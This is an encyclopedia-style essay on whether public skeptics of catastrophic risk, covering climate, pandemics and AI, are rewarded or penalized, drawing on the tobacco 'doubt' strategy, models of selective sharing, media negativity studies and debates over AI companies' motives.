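# Rewards for contrarian skepticism about catastrophic risk

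## What counts as contrarian skepticism, and how rewards can distort it

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills people or causes ruin on a very large scale. Common modern examples are pandemics, extreme climate change and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A risk is existential if the event could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. Alarm here means public argument that a catastrophe is likely enough to justify costly action, whether or not the argument exaggerates the risk.

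A contrarian skeptic is someone who publicly argues, against prominent warnings, that a catastrophe is unlikely, mild or imaginary. Examples include a blogger who attributes recent warming to natural cycles and a commentator who insisted in early 2020 that the new coronavirus would be no deadlier than seasonal flu. In AI, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that the idea of AI systems escaping control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her remark as typical of this kind of skepticism. The definition covers all three people without implying that their arguments are equally good.

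Contrarian skeptics can gain or lose attention, income, professional standing and public office. Some observers think dismissing catastrophe is rewarded, others think alarm is rewarded more, and others think audiences reward confidence on either side. How large the risks are is a separate question.

### What exactly a skeptic doubts

A person can doubt that a hazard exists, that it would be severe, or that a proposed remedy is worth its cost.

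| Doubt | Climate | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard exists | The planet is not warming, or people are not the cause | The outbreak is an artifact of more testing | Machines much smarter than people will never exist |
| It would be severe | Warming will be slow and mostly harmless | The virus is no worse than flu | AI will fail in small ways first, and engineers will fix it |
| The remedy is worth its cost | Cutting emissions costs more than it saves | Closing schools does more harm than the virus | Work on extinction risk takes attention from bias and surveillance |

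Climate researchers have done most of the work of classifying skepticism. Capstick and Pidgeon (2013), in *What is climate change scepticism?*, start from a scheme by the climatologist Stefan Rahmstorf, who separated doubt that the planet is warming, doubt that people cause it and doubt that it will do harm. They group these as doubts about the science and distinguish them from response skepticism, which is doubt that action on climate will achieve anything. In discussion groups and a survey of 500 people in Britain, they found that response skepticism was more strongly associated with a lack of concern about the climate than doubt about the science was.

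In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) distinguish "denialists", who see no danger, from "skeptics", who accept some danger but doubt its extent. These labels come from opponents of both views. The researchers classify the arguments by the kind of mistake they think each one makes.

Doubt about remedies should be treated separately, because much of the public argument is now about remedies and the word "contrarian" fits this kind of doubt least well. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, analyzed about 255,000 documents from 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs. From 2008 on, the think tanks wrote more about the failings of climate policy than about anything else. But the researchers acknowledge that mainstream experts also make a few of the claims in their catalog, such as that carbon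 capture and storage technology is unproven. Climatologists can judge whether the planet is warming, but whether a carbon tax is worthwhile also depends on economics and on what people value, so there is less of an expert consensus to dissent from. Someone who accepts the hazard and objects only to the cost of the remedy is not a contrarian skeptic in the sense defined above, even if they vote the same way as one.

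### Contrarian to whom?

A dissenter always dissents from some particular group, and may agree perfectly well with another. The US Congress is a good illustration. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, used a language model to find contrarian claims in three decades of floor speeches. They estimate that a Republican speaking about climate makes such a claim 9.5 percent of the time, and a Democrat 0.77 percent. Party and ideology were by far the strongest predictors. Fossil-fuel jobs in the district and campaign money from fossil-fuel companies also went with more contrarian claims, but weakly. So a Republican senator who disputes the climatologists is dissenting from the field while agreeing with a good part of the senator's own party. (Only a good part: at 9.5 percent, most Republican speeches on the subject contain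 no such claim.)

In AI the positions were reversed. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about hostile superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. This contradicted some very famous people, and the press treated it as contrarian. But as far as surveys of AI researchers can show, a researcher who dismissed extinction risk that year agreed with most colleagues. By the time of Mitchell's interview, dismissing the risk meant contradicting eminent colleagues as well as celebrities. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, had left Google in 2023 so that he could warn about the technology freely.

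A reward for dissent differs from a reward for conformity, even when the same person receives both for the same sentence. A newspaper that wants a fresh angle rewards dissent, while a political party, an employer or a like-minded donor rewards agreement. One rough way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen to the reward if the view became common. An editor would lose interest once many people held the view, but a party would probably keep supporting the person who expressed it. A scientist who disputes climate research might be rewarded by both the editor and the party while losing the respect of colleagues, so it would be misleading to call the total "the reward for being a contrarian".

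### Selection by reward

Contrarian skepticism can bring attention, income, office and standing in the field, meaning respect, citations, posts and invitations from other researchers. These rewards can distort public debate by determining who is heard, without changing what anyone believes (selection by reward), or by changing what a person believes or is willing to say (shift by reward).

Selection is the less familiar way that rewards distort what the public hears, and its effect can be large. Suppose one hundred experts give honest estimates of the chance of some catastrophe, spread evenly from 0 to 20 percent, so the average is 10 percent. If a television producer prefers reassuring guests and invites the ten experts with the lowest estimates, the public hears an average of about 1 percent, though no expert has lied or changed their mind. The average would be about 19 percent if the producer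 preferred frightening guests and invited the ten experts with the highest estimates.

A milder preference also distorts what the public hears. If the producer draws guests only from the lowest fraction *f* of these experts, their estimates average 10 × *f* percent, so leaving out the more worried half (*f* = 0.5) halves the average to 5 percent. Inviting five guests from each end brings the average back to 10 percent, but viewers see one camp near zero and another near 20, when ninety of the hundred experts sit in between. Cross-examining the guests would not reveal either distortion, because both come entirely from the choice of guests.

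*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a real case from medicine. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but warned that the drugs used to suppress them could be dangerous. His group judged the drugs by counting deaths, which takes years. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, counted irregular heartbeats, which takes days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate such drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies canceled his contracts. In 1989 a randomized trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands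 of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner think the money did not corrupt Morganroth, because he had advocated the same method before the companies hired him. They write that industry "did not need to corrupt a single individual".

To rule out unconscious corruption as well, they built a computer model whose researchers cannot be corrupted. Twenty simulated researchers choose between a better treatment, which works 50 percent of the time, and a worse one, which works 45 percent of the time. They share results and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Their methods differ slightly, and some make the worse treatment look better than it is. A company pays for extra experiments by any researcher whose method overstates the worse treatment's success rate by more than 3 percentage points. Newcomers copy the methods of established researchers, especially those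 who run the most experiments.

Even modest company funding made the group considerably less likely to settle on the better treatment. This happened only when researchers already used different methods, because otherwise the company had nobody to pick out. A public agency that funded the most productive researchers made things worse, because company money had already made its recipients productive.

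How far this applies to catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment. A speaker's agency or a think tank can favor an expert whose views suit it, much as a drug company can. But cardiologists could settle the question with a trial within a few years. No such trial is possible for human extinction, so selection should, if anything, be harder to correct in that field.

### Shift by reward

Shift ranges from lying to keeping quiet about one's doubts to sincerely changing one's mind. The sincere kind is the hardest to spot and has some good experimental support. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed experienced debaters at international competitions where the organizers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe factual claims that favored their own side and grew more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it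 persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the payment for accurate answers was ten times higher.

That is fairly strong evidence that arguing for a position can change what the arguer believes. It is weaker evidence about careers, because these debaters were given a side for an afternoon and weren't offered a salary for being reassuring. A professional skeptic or alarmist who argues one case for twenty years might drift much further, or might have held the view all along, and it is hard to tell which because careers aren't assigned at random.

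Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether rewards select people who already favor a conclusion or change what people conclude. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen sympathetic researchers, or the researchers may have softened their conclusions, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

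Research on artificial sweeteners provides a little more evidence. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020), in *Correction*, report that 18 of 22 reviews by authors with financial ties to the food industry reached favorable conclusions about sweeteners and body weight, against 1 of 9 by authors without such ties. The original paper, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, adds that competitors of the sweetener industry had funded all four unfavorable reviews by authors with ties, so those conclusions also matched a financial interest. It also reports that five reviews drew favorable conclusions from unfavorable results, all by authors with ties. A gap between an author's own results and conclusions looks more like shift than selection, though five reviews is a small sample.

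The most useful evidence about an individual is usually whether the view or the reward came first. If the speaker already held the view, selection is the more likely explanation. If the view changed after the reward arrived, the reward may have shifted it, but the speaker may also have been responding honestly to new evidence.

### What a motive can and cannot tell a listener

Some public doubt is politicized skepticism, which people voice for a purpose other than understanding the subject better. Documenting such a purpose does not show that the doubt is mistaken, since even a coal company's lobbyist can make a correct calculation.

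Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, puts the point in terms of probability. Suppose a sprinkler runs only at night and makes the sidewalk slippery. Knowing that it is night tells you something about the sidewalk, but once you know whether the sprinkler is on, the hour tells you nothing further. He thinks that arguments and speakers are related in the same way:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

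A listener who can fully assess an argument learns almost nothing more from knowing who made it, and the same should hold for the speaker's finances. But as Yudkowsky acknowledges, a listener who has checked every step may still not know what counterevidence the speaker left out. The speaker's motive is therefore still relevant to judging what might be missing.

Both camps in the AI debate have been tempted to argue from motive. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has accused people who invest heavily in AI companies of using talk of extinction as a diversion. Swoboda and colleagues test the claims behind such charges, regardless of who makes them. They find no evidence that talk of extinction drives investment in AI, and suggest that the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. On the other side, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy first promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations"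 of the skeptics, but some pages later they take the better position that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any skeptic has a hidden agenda.

Most people cannot assess a technical argument about climate sensitivity or machine learning, though, and for them incentives are legitimate evidence. Goldman lists five things such a listener can use: the arguments as the experts present them, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best. Anyone can check whether an eclipse happened when predicted, but catastrophes are rare, and nobody would survive to confirm a forecast of human extinction. Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman argues that if a listener has good evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and no other evidence to use, the listener should trust the rival.

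How much a listener should discount an expert's reassurance depends on how much the incentive changes what the expert would say. If a listener starts at even odds on whether a risk is low or high, and a disinterested expert who is right 80 percent of the time says it is low, the listener should become 80 percent confident that it is. An expert who profits from reassurance might say "low" 99 percent of the time if the risk were low and 80 percent of the time if it were high. Hearing "low" from this expert should move the same listener from even odds to only about 55 percent. The incentive makes the testimony nearly uninformative, but it doesn't turn it into evidence that the risk is high. If the same expert says "high", against their own interest, the listener should be about 95 percent confident that the risk is high. Winkle's warning about the heart drugs deserved extra weight for this reason.

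Counting experts requires similar care. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Ten reassuring television guests fail this test if the producer could have found ten such guests whether or not the danger was real. Goldman also warns that a whole discipline can share a bias, as when researchers competing for funds habitually overstate the strength of their evidence. Outsiders will have great difficulty detecting such a bias, which could affect a field that studies catastrophes as easily as one that sells medicines.

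## The view that dismissing catastrophe pays

Many people who warn of catastrophes think the rewards favor those who dismiss the warnings. Precautions are expensive, and certain firms would pay much of the cost. Those firms have money to spend on spreading doubt, and many ordinary people would also rather hear that they can carry on as before. A skeptic with good credentials can therefore attract sponsors and a grateful audience, even without seeking them. People who hold this view usually give cigarettes as their first example.

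### The tobacco strategy

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Six months later, doctors at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital completed a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumors. As Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) recount in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, the heads of six large US tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and agreed, at a meeting in December 1953, to use scientific research to counter such findings. They put a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, in charge of a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized favorable research and cast doubt on the rest.

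*Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Oreskes and Conway (2011), draws on company documents that came out in lawsuits in the 1990s to describe what it calls the tobacco strategy. Tobacco companies could delay regulation without proving that cigarettes were safe. They only needed the question to look open, since officials are slow to regulate a product while scientists appear to disagree about it. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo. The companies' own research had already linked smoking to disease by the time the campaign began. The book argues that a loose group of senior scientists with ties to industry and politics later used the same strategy on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

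Few people believe a company spokesman who says the science is unsettled, so scientists who would say it were useful to the firms. These scientists did not have to be specialists. The physicist Frederick Seitz directed a program for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds from 1979 to 1985. According to Oreskes and Conway, the program paid for biomedical research and cultivated experts who could testify in court. Brandt argues in *Inventing conflicts of interest* (2012) that the whole campaign depended on giving academics a stake in the industry.

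Groups that warn of a hazard could in principle also sponsor, publish and criticize research, but this is expensive. The European Environment Agency points out, in a study of the later fight over second-hand smoke, that corporations are more likely than public health groups to have the resources for it. This is the main reason to think that doubt about a profitable hazard pays better than alarm about it.

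### Misleading people with honest research

The tobacco companies paid for studies and published the ones they liked, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. They also publicized independent studies that suited them, which the researchers call selective sharing. The researchers built a computer model to find out how well each method works.

As in Holman and Bruner's model, simulated scientists compare two treatments and learn from each other's results. Treatment A works half the time and treatment B is slightly better. The new model adds simulated policymakers, who run no trials and rely on what they hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist forwards only those results that make B look worse than A, without paying anyone or inventing data. Under a wide range of conditions, the scientists correctly settle on B while the policymakers become almost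 certain that A is better.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that B works 55 percent of the time and each study treats ten patients. By chance alone, about 26 percent of honest studies will find that B worked for fewer than five of the ten. Now take a reader who starts at even odds on whether B works 55 percent or 45 percent of the time. After reading some studies, the reader's odds that B is better should be

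(0.55 / 0.45)^(successes − failures)

If twenty studies report a total of 110 successes and 90 failures, a reader who sees them all should be about 98 percent confident that B is better. If the propagandist forwards only five of them, in each of which B worked for four patients out of ten, the reader sees 20 successes and 30 failures, all accurately reported, and should be only about 12 percent confident.

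Larger studies would make selective sharing much harder. With 100 patients per study, about 13 percent of studies would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand would. Weatherall and colleagues find that selective sharing works best when the question is difficult, the studies are small, many scientists are working on it and each policymaker listens to only a few of them. Under those conditions, it is often a better strategy than biased production, which costs more and can discredit the sponsor.

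So a firm can benefit from a doubter it has never met. The doubter's only reward may be a larger audience, but even that small reward can select for people who express doubt.

The model cannot show that the tobacco campaign delayed regulation. The researchers concede that regulation might have been slow anyway, because many doctors and legislators smoked and the companies also gave money to politicians. They think the model and the historical record together make a strong case, which seems fair. The argument is weaker when applied to human extinction. In the model, a policymaker who consults more scientists gets closer to the truth, because the average of all the trials is right. With extinction there are no trials to average, so someone who wants the question to look open has much less evidence to hide.

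### Baum on superintelligence

Seth Baum, who directs a think tank on extreme risks, asked in a 2018 paper whether anyone might use this strategy on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* briefly summarizes the paper.

Baum distinguishes politicized skepticism, which might aim to prevent a regulation, from intellectual skepticism, which scholarship needs. He admits that the two are often hard to tell apart because one remark can serve both purposes.

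Baum then finds hints of the political kind in three groups. The first is academics who wanted to protect AI's reputation after earlier hype had ended in funding cuts. He quotes advice from a 2018 essay not to fear AI but to marvel at the skill of the specialists who build it.

The second group is public intellectuals, with the psychologist Steven Pinker as the example. Some observers had compared Pinker's dismissal of superintelligence to politicized doubt about climate change. Baum considers Pinker's arguments poorly informed and thinks they seem to advance a broader story about human progress, but he says he knows of no documentation of Pinker's motives.

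The third group is corporate leaders, including Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. One commentator guessed that Zuckerberg played down the danger to keep people from seeing computers as inherently risky. Baum repeats this guess but says it may be only conjecture. He does not claim to know any of these people's motives, and unlike the historians of tobacco, he had no internal memos to quote.

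Baum found that politicized skepticism about superintelligence existed at most on a small scale, far below that seen with tobacco or the climate. Much of the debate took place in academic journals and was civil. When the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article with a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had warned about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, he added an apology for it. Baum also noted that the skeptics ran no advertising campaigns. But in 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund that planned to buy digital ads and, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, named countering "doomer" calls as one of its goals.

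Baum's forecast has held up better than his description. He expected companies to politicize doubt only if regulation threatened large profits, as had happened in other industries. ExxonMobil publicly cast doubt on the science of climate change even though its own scientists had confirmed it, so even an AI company full of worried engineers might publicly cast doubt on the risks of AI.

He also gave reasons to think such a campaign would work unusually well. The people who know most about the technology are the ones building it, as if tobacco agronomists were also the authorities on lung cancer. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks where people get their news. The uncertainty may last, because a test that settled the matter might cause the catastrophe. Forecasts about AI also depend on concepts of intelligence that nobody has clearly defined, whereas climate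 forecasts rest on fairly simple physics.

Baum takes no side on whether the skeptics are right. He allows that politicized skepticism could do some good if it blocked a harmful regulation.

### Yampolskiy on conflicts of interest

In a 2021 paper, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that AI researchers and executives have a conflict of interest that any ethics panel would flag. Their careers, research funds, prestige and stock options depend on developing AI without obstruction. He cites the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something if his salary depends on not understanding it. If researchers and executives admitted that their product might be dangerous, they could face outside review, extra safety costs that slow them down, a moratorium or even a ban.

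Yampolskiy calls the skeptics smart and ethical people who have made a mistake. He thinks ordinary biases, such as the tendency to believe that bad things happen to others, add to the effect of money. So he is mostly describing people whose sincere views have shifted because of rewards. He also reports one case that is closer to pressure. After a paper appeared on how someone might deliberately build a malicious AI, senior researchers told its authors they were worried about how it might affect the development and funding of AI research. This account comes from a committed participant in the debate, and expressing worry about a paper's effects falls short of suppressing it.

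Studies of cancer drugs and sweeteners resemble one of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking and whose side effects experts have disputed. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors' Positions on Harms of Varenicline* compares opinion pieces about the drug. Of the 80 pieces with drug-industry funding or an author with a conflict of interest, 84 percent took a positive view of its role in helping smokers quit, compared with 39 percent of the other 141. Selection could account for this large gap too.

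Yampolskiy's version of the argument overstates how much salaries stop people in AI from seeing the danger. If they had that effect, few warnings would come from inside the industry. Baum cites a survey of 45 projects that aimed to build AI with general, human-like abilities, and only two of them dismissed concerns about the risks.

A defender of the argument could reply that people can protect their income without denying the hazard. They can agree that AI might be catastrophic and still object to each proposed rule. Another survey that Baum cites, of 600 technology entrepreneurs, fits this reply. The entrepreneurs held mostly liberal opinions but tended to oppose government regulation, though this may be because they have dealt with regulators. Sinclair's remark probably describes what people in the industry think of remedies better than what they think of the risk. If so, the conflict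 of interest produces fewer contrarian skeptics than Yampolskiy supposes, and more people who accept the danger but oppose costly measures against it.

### The audience for reassurance

The public, as well as sponsors, can want experts to dismiss a risk. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the tobacco companies wanted evidence that would convince smokers they had nothing to fear. Smokers had good reason to welcome it, since otherwise they had to quit or keep smoking in fear. A restaurant owner facing a lockdown or a miner facing a carbon tax is in a similar position. Anyone who would lose something because of a precaution has some reason to hope it is unnecessary, and to listen to an expert who says so.

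Yampolskiy, borrowing from Baum, adds a non-financial motive. Many people take pride in being good at things, and a machine that could outdo them at everything threatens that pride, so they may reject the idea of superintelligence even if it is true.

Wishful thinking should be easier when a catastrophe would be shared. A smoker who wrongly believes that cigarettes are harmless may die of the mistake, and so has a good reason to check. But a voter who wrongly dismisses a pandemic or a rogue AI barely affects what the government does about it, so the comforting belief adds almost nothing to that voter's own danger. For the same reason, groundless fear has little consequence for the person who holds it, but only if that person would not have to pay for the precautions. This suggests that demand for reassurance should be concentrated among people who would have to pay for them.

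The evidence that people are rewarded for dismissing catastrophic risk is modest. For instance, the link between fossil-fuel jobs in a district and contrarian speeches in Congress was weak.

The general public seems to have little interest in being reassured about AI. In 2025, the heads of Leading the Future promised to "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). As the 2026 US midterm elections approached, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI-funded political groups were changing tactics amid a backlash from both parties' voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates and found that the AI-funded ads often did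 not mention AI. Ads from the rival network, which favors regulation and receives money from the AI company Anthropic, also left it out, so the omission doesn't prove that reassurance in particular is unpopular. Still, if voters badly wanted to hear that AI is safe, an industry with so much to spend would probably tell them.

One explanation is that most voters do not expect to pay for AI precautions. The obvious costs would fall on developers, their investors and firms that rely on the technology. If this is right, investors should be more receptive than voters to skepticism about AI risk.

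### Doubters nobody paid

The view explains why doubt spreads, but it is much worse at explaining why people doubt in the first place. Most of the skeptics Baum discusses showed no sign of industry ties. Many AI researchers had grown skeptical because decades of grand predictions had failed, which is a respectable reason, and they would have held the same opinion even if no company had found it useful. Baum points out that this independence makes them more persuasive, and that other people can use their sincere opinions to mislead.

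The tobacco companies supported at least one scientist whose research was entirely sound. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Weatherall and colleagues, following Oreskes and Conway, explain that this helped the industry by giving people something other than cigarettes to blame. The industry supported work that helped cigarette sales, which usually meant work that raised doubt, but in this case meant a correct warning about a different product.

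This matters for AI because it is unclear what the companies selling it want the public to believe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy and fend off regulation by talking constantly about possible future dangers. Baum foresaw something like this in 2018 and compared it to "greenwashing", or advertising one's concern for the environment. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) suggests that frightening talk from chief executives, which looks like a poor sales pitch to consumers, may appeal to investors and large customers. None of this establishes why any executive issues warnings. But an AI company that warns its product might kill everyone also advertises how powerful the product is, whereas the same warning could hardly have helped a tobacco company sell cigarettes.

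Baum suggests that sincere skeptics should decline speaking invitations from hosts who would use their remarks as a political tool. A skeptic who follows this advice is harder to exploit. But if the skeptic is right, the public misses a correct opinion because of how the host would have used it.

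## The view that alarm pays more and skeptics are penalized

Some observers think alarm is rewarded more than skepticism. They say a person who predicts disaster gets readers and looks serious and caring, while a person who expects things to be fine looks naive or paid to say so. Steven Pinker, whose dismissal of superintelligence Baum criticized, made the best-known case for this view in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which argues that human life has improved enormously and can keep improving.

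### Why pessimists sound serious

Part of the argument is that news favors bad events. Pinker, in *The World Might Not Be As Disastrous As We Think It Is*, an extract from the book, points out that no journalist reports live from a country where war has not broken out. Bad things can happen in an afternoon, but improvements such as longer lives take decades, so a daily paper tends to miss them. Readers then judge how common a danger is by how easily they remember examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Americans rank tornadoes above asthma as a cause of death, although tornadoes kill about 50 of them a year and asthma kills more than 4,000. A columnist who lists the week's worst events worldwide will therefore seem to have a good case that civilization is in danger.

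The rest of the argument is about reputation. Quartz's *Knee-jerk cynicism is a failure of critical reasoning* quotes Pinker's claim that people have equated pessimism with "moral seriousness" since the Hebrew prophets, and that intellectuals can gain "instant gravitas" by treating an unsolved problem as a symptom of a sick society. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Wielding data against doom and gloom*, he said that the press considers optimism frivolous even when it just reports the data, and one editor called it "advertising".

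Pinker accepts that some pessimism is useful. Quartz's reviewer goes further, arguing that people who complained loudly about war and civil rights helped bring about some of the progress Pinker celebrates. If warnings get problems fixed, the public has good reason to reward them.

The argument about news also fits catastrophic risk less well than it fits crime or terrorism. Human extinction has never happened, so journalists have no footage of it and readers have no examples to remember. The availability heuristic should therefore make people neglect the risk. AI may be an exception, because films have given people vivid memories of fictional machine takeovers. The journalist Benj Edwards suggested this to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

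Pinker's career is a poor example of skeptics being penalized. Bill Gates called *Enlightenment Now* his favorite book of all time, and a profile, *Why do people love to hate Steven Pinker*, describes a year of appearances on PBS, NPR, the BBC and HBO. But Pinker was already famous, and an unknown optimist might have had more trouble getting on television.

### Amabile's book reviewers

People who think pessimism sounds clever often cite an experiment by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, published in 1983 as "Brilliant but Cruel". The paper opens with a line from *Forbes*: "Only pessimism sounds profound. Optimism sounds superficial."

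The Dish (2014) quotes the journalist Clive Thompson's description of Amabile's experiment. Amabile showed 55 students excerpts from two book reviews in *The New York Times*. The same person had written both, but Amabile removed the name and edited each excerpt to make a positive and a negative version. She told Thompson that the students thought the negative reviewer was smarter "by a lot". Most also called that reviewer more competent, and the students thought the negative reviewer was crueler and less warm.

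*Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent* reprints the abstract of Amabile's paper. According to the abstract, Amabile ran two studies and used excerpts from real positive and negative reviews. Negative reviewers seemed more intelligent even when independent judges had rated the positive review's content as better and more forceful.

A companion paper from 1982 suggests that people anticipate this reward. Justin Berg describes it in a chapter of *Creativity at Work* (Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller, 2020). Amabile and a colleague made some people feel insecure about their intellect and led others to expect an audience of higher status than themselves. Both groups judged other people's work more harshly. The expected reward seems to have shifted at least what people were willing to say.

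However, these experiments concern criticism of somebody's work, not pessimism about the future. A reviewer who pans a book predicting human extinction is being negative in Amabile's sense, and is also a contrarian skeptic. If her result carries over to public debate, that reviewer should benefit as much as a gloomy critic of *Enlightenment Now*. Her result therefore supports the claim that attacking other people's ideas makes a person look clever, but it provides little evidence on whether alarm is rewarded more than reassurance.

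Looking clever is also weak evidence of being right. Berg asked circus professionals to predict how audiences would like new acts. Managers were harsher judges than the people who create acts, but their predictions were less accurate than creators' predictions about other people's acts, and no more accurate than laypeople's.

### What a negative word is worth

Readers prefer bad news, though the preference is small in the best experiment on it. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. Upworthy wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. The analysis covered 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines that visitors saw more than 205 million times in total. The researchers counted the positive and negative words in each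 headline.

In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by about 1 percent. On average, 1.39 percent of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42 percent, or roughly three extra clicks for every 10,000 people.

Visitors saw each headline about 3,800 times on average. At that sample size, a headline with one extra negative word would beat an otherwise equal rival only about 55 percent of the time, because luck would affect the result much more than the word. The advantage could still add up for an editor who publishes thousands of stories and always runs the winning headline.

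Words expressing fear did worse at attracting clicks than negative words in general. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fearful words would increase clicks, but they slightly reduced them. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that fear and anger might matter more when people decide what to share, since sharing is public and clicking is private. Negative stories do seem to be shared more, as the title of *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* indicates.

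The study tested headlines on a site famous for clickbait, so it does not show whether a writer who frightens readers for ten years earns more than one who calms them. It is also hard to use as evidence that alarm is rewarded, because the most common negative word in the headlines was "wrong". An article called "Why the AI Doomsayers Are Wrong" would count as more negative than one called "Why the AI Doomsayers Are Right", and should get slightly more clicks.

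### The claim that AI companies profit from fear

In AI, the usual version of this view is that fear attracts attention, makes the product seem powerful and leads to rules that hurt smaller rivals. Andrew Ng makes all of these points in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in the newsletter The Batch. He thinks some entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, on the reasoning that anything powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He also accuses companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors, including developers who release their models openly. Others, he says, can use fear to pose as saviors or to sell services that help companies comply with new rules.

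Ng also describes how sincere people might drift toward alarm. He says he has seen people make mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. Having taken a public position, they feel obliged to stay consistent with it. Rewards could plausibly shift people's views this way, and the account fits the finding that debaters come to believe the side they argue. It would apply equally to a skeptic who gets applause for mocking doomsayers. Ng himself has dismissed the risk since at least 2015, which could reflect the same pressure to be consistent or simply a settled opinion. He admits that any specific person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about policies.

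Weiss-Blatt cites figures on readership. A *Guardian* writer reported that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. Ian Hogarth's essay on the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. She wants reporters to tell readers who funds such warnings, and names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn among the main funders.

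A factor of five is far larger than the effect of a negative word at Upworthy, but it comes from comparing two different articles, one of which had a headline about everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The other was about wonderful things AI might do, so the comparison doesn't show how an article arguing that AI won't kill anyone would perform. Weiss-Blatt also reports that the mood later moved from threat toward opportunity, and that people worried about extinction began to talk about national security instead. If she is right, talk of extinction had become less rewarding, at least for a while.

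The risk of human extinction from AI returned to the headlines in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces its return to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies and countries to slow down together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace on a single Saturday.

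Critics responded by questioning the motives behind the warnings:

- Ng called them science fiction and a public-relations wave meant to shape regulation, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.
- Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and said that the leaders warning of it "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", as Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported.
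- Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, wrote that everyone selling the story of extinction "is selling you something".
- Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called it a story that the AI industry itself had imposed.
- Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing.

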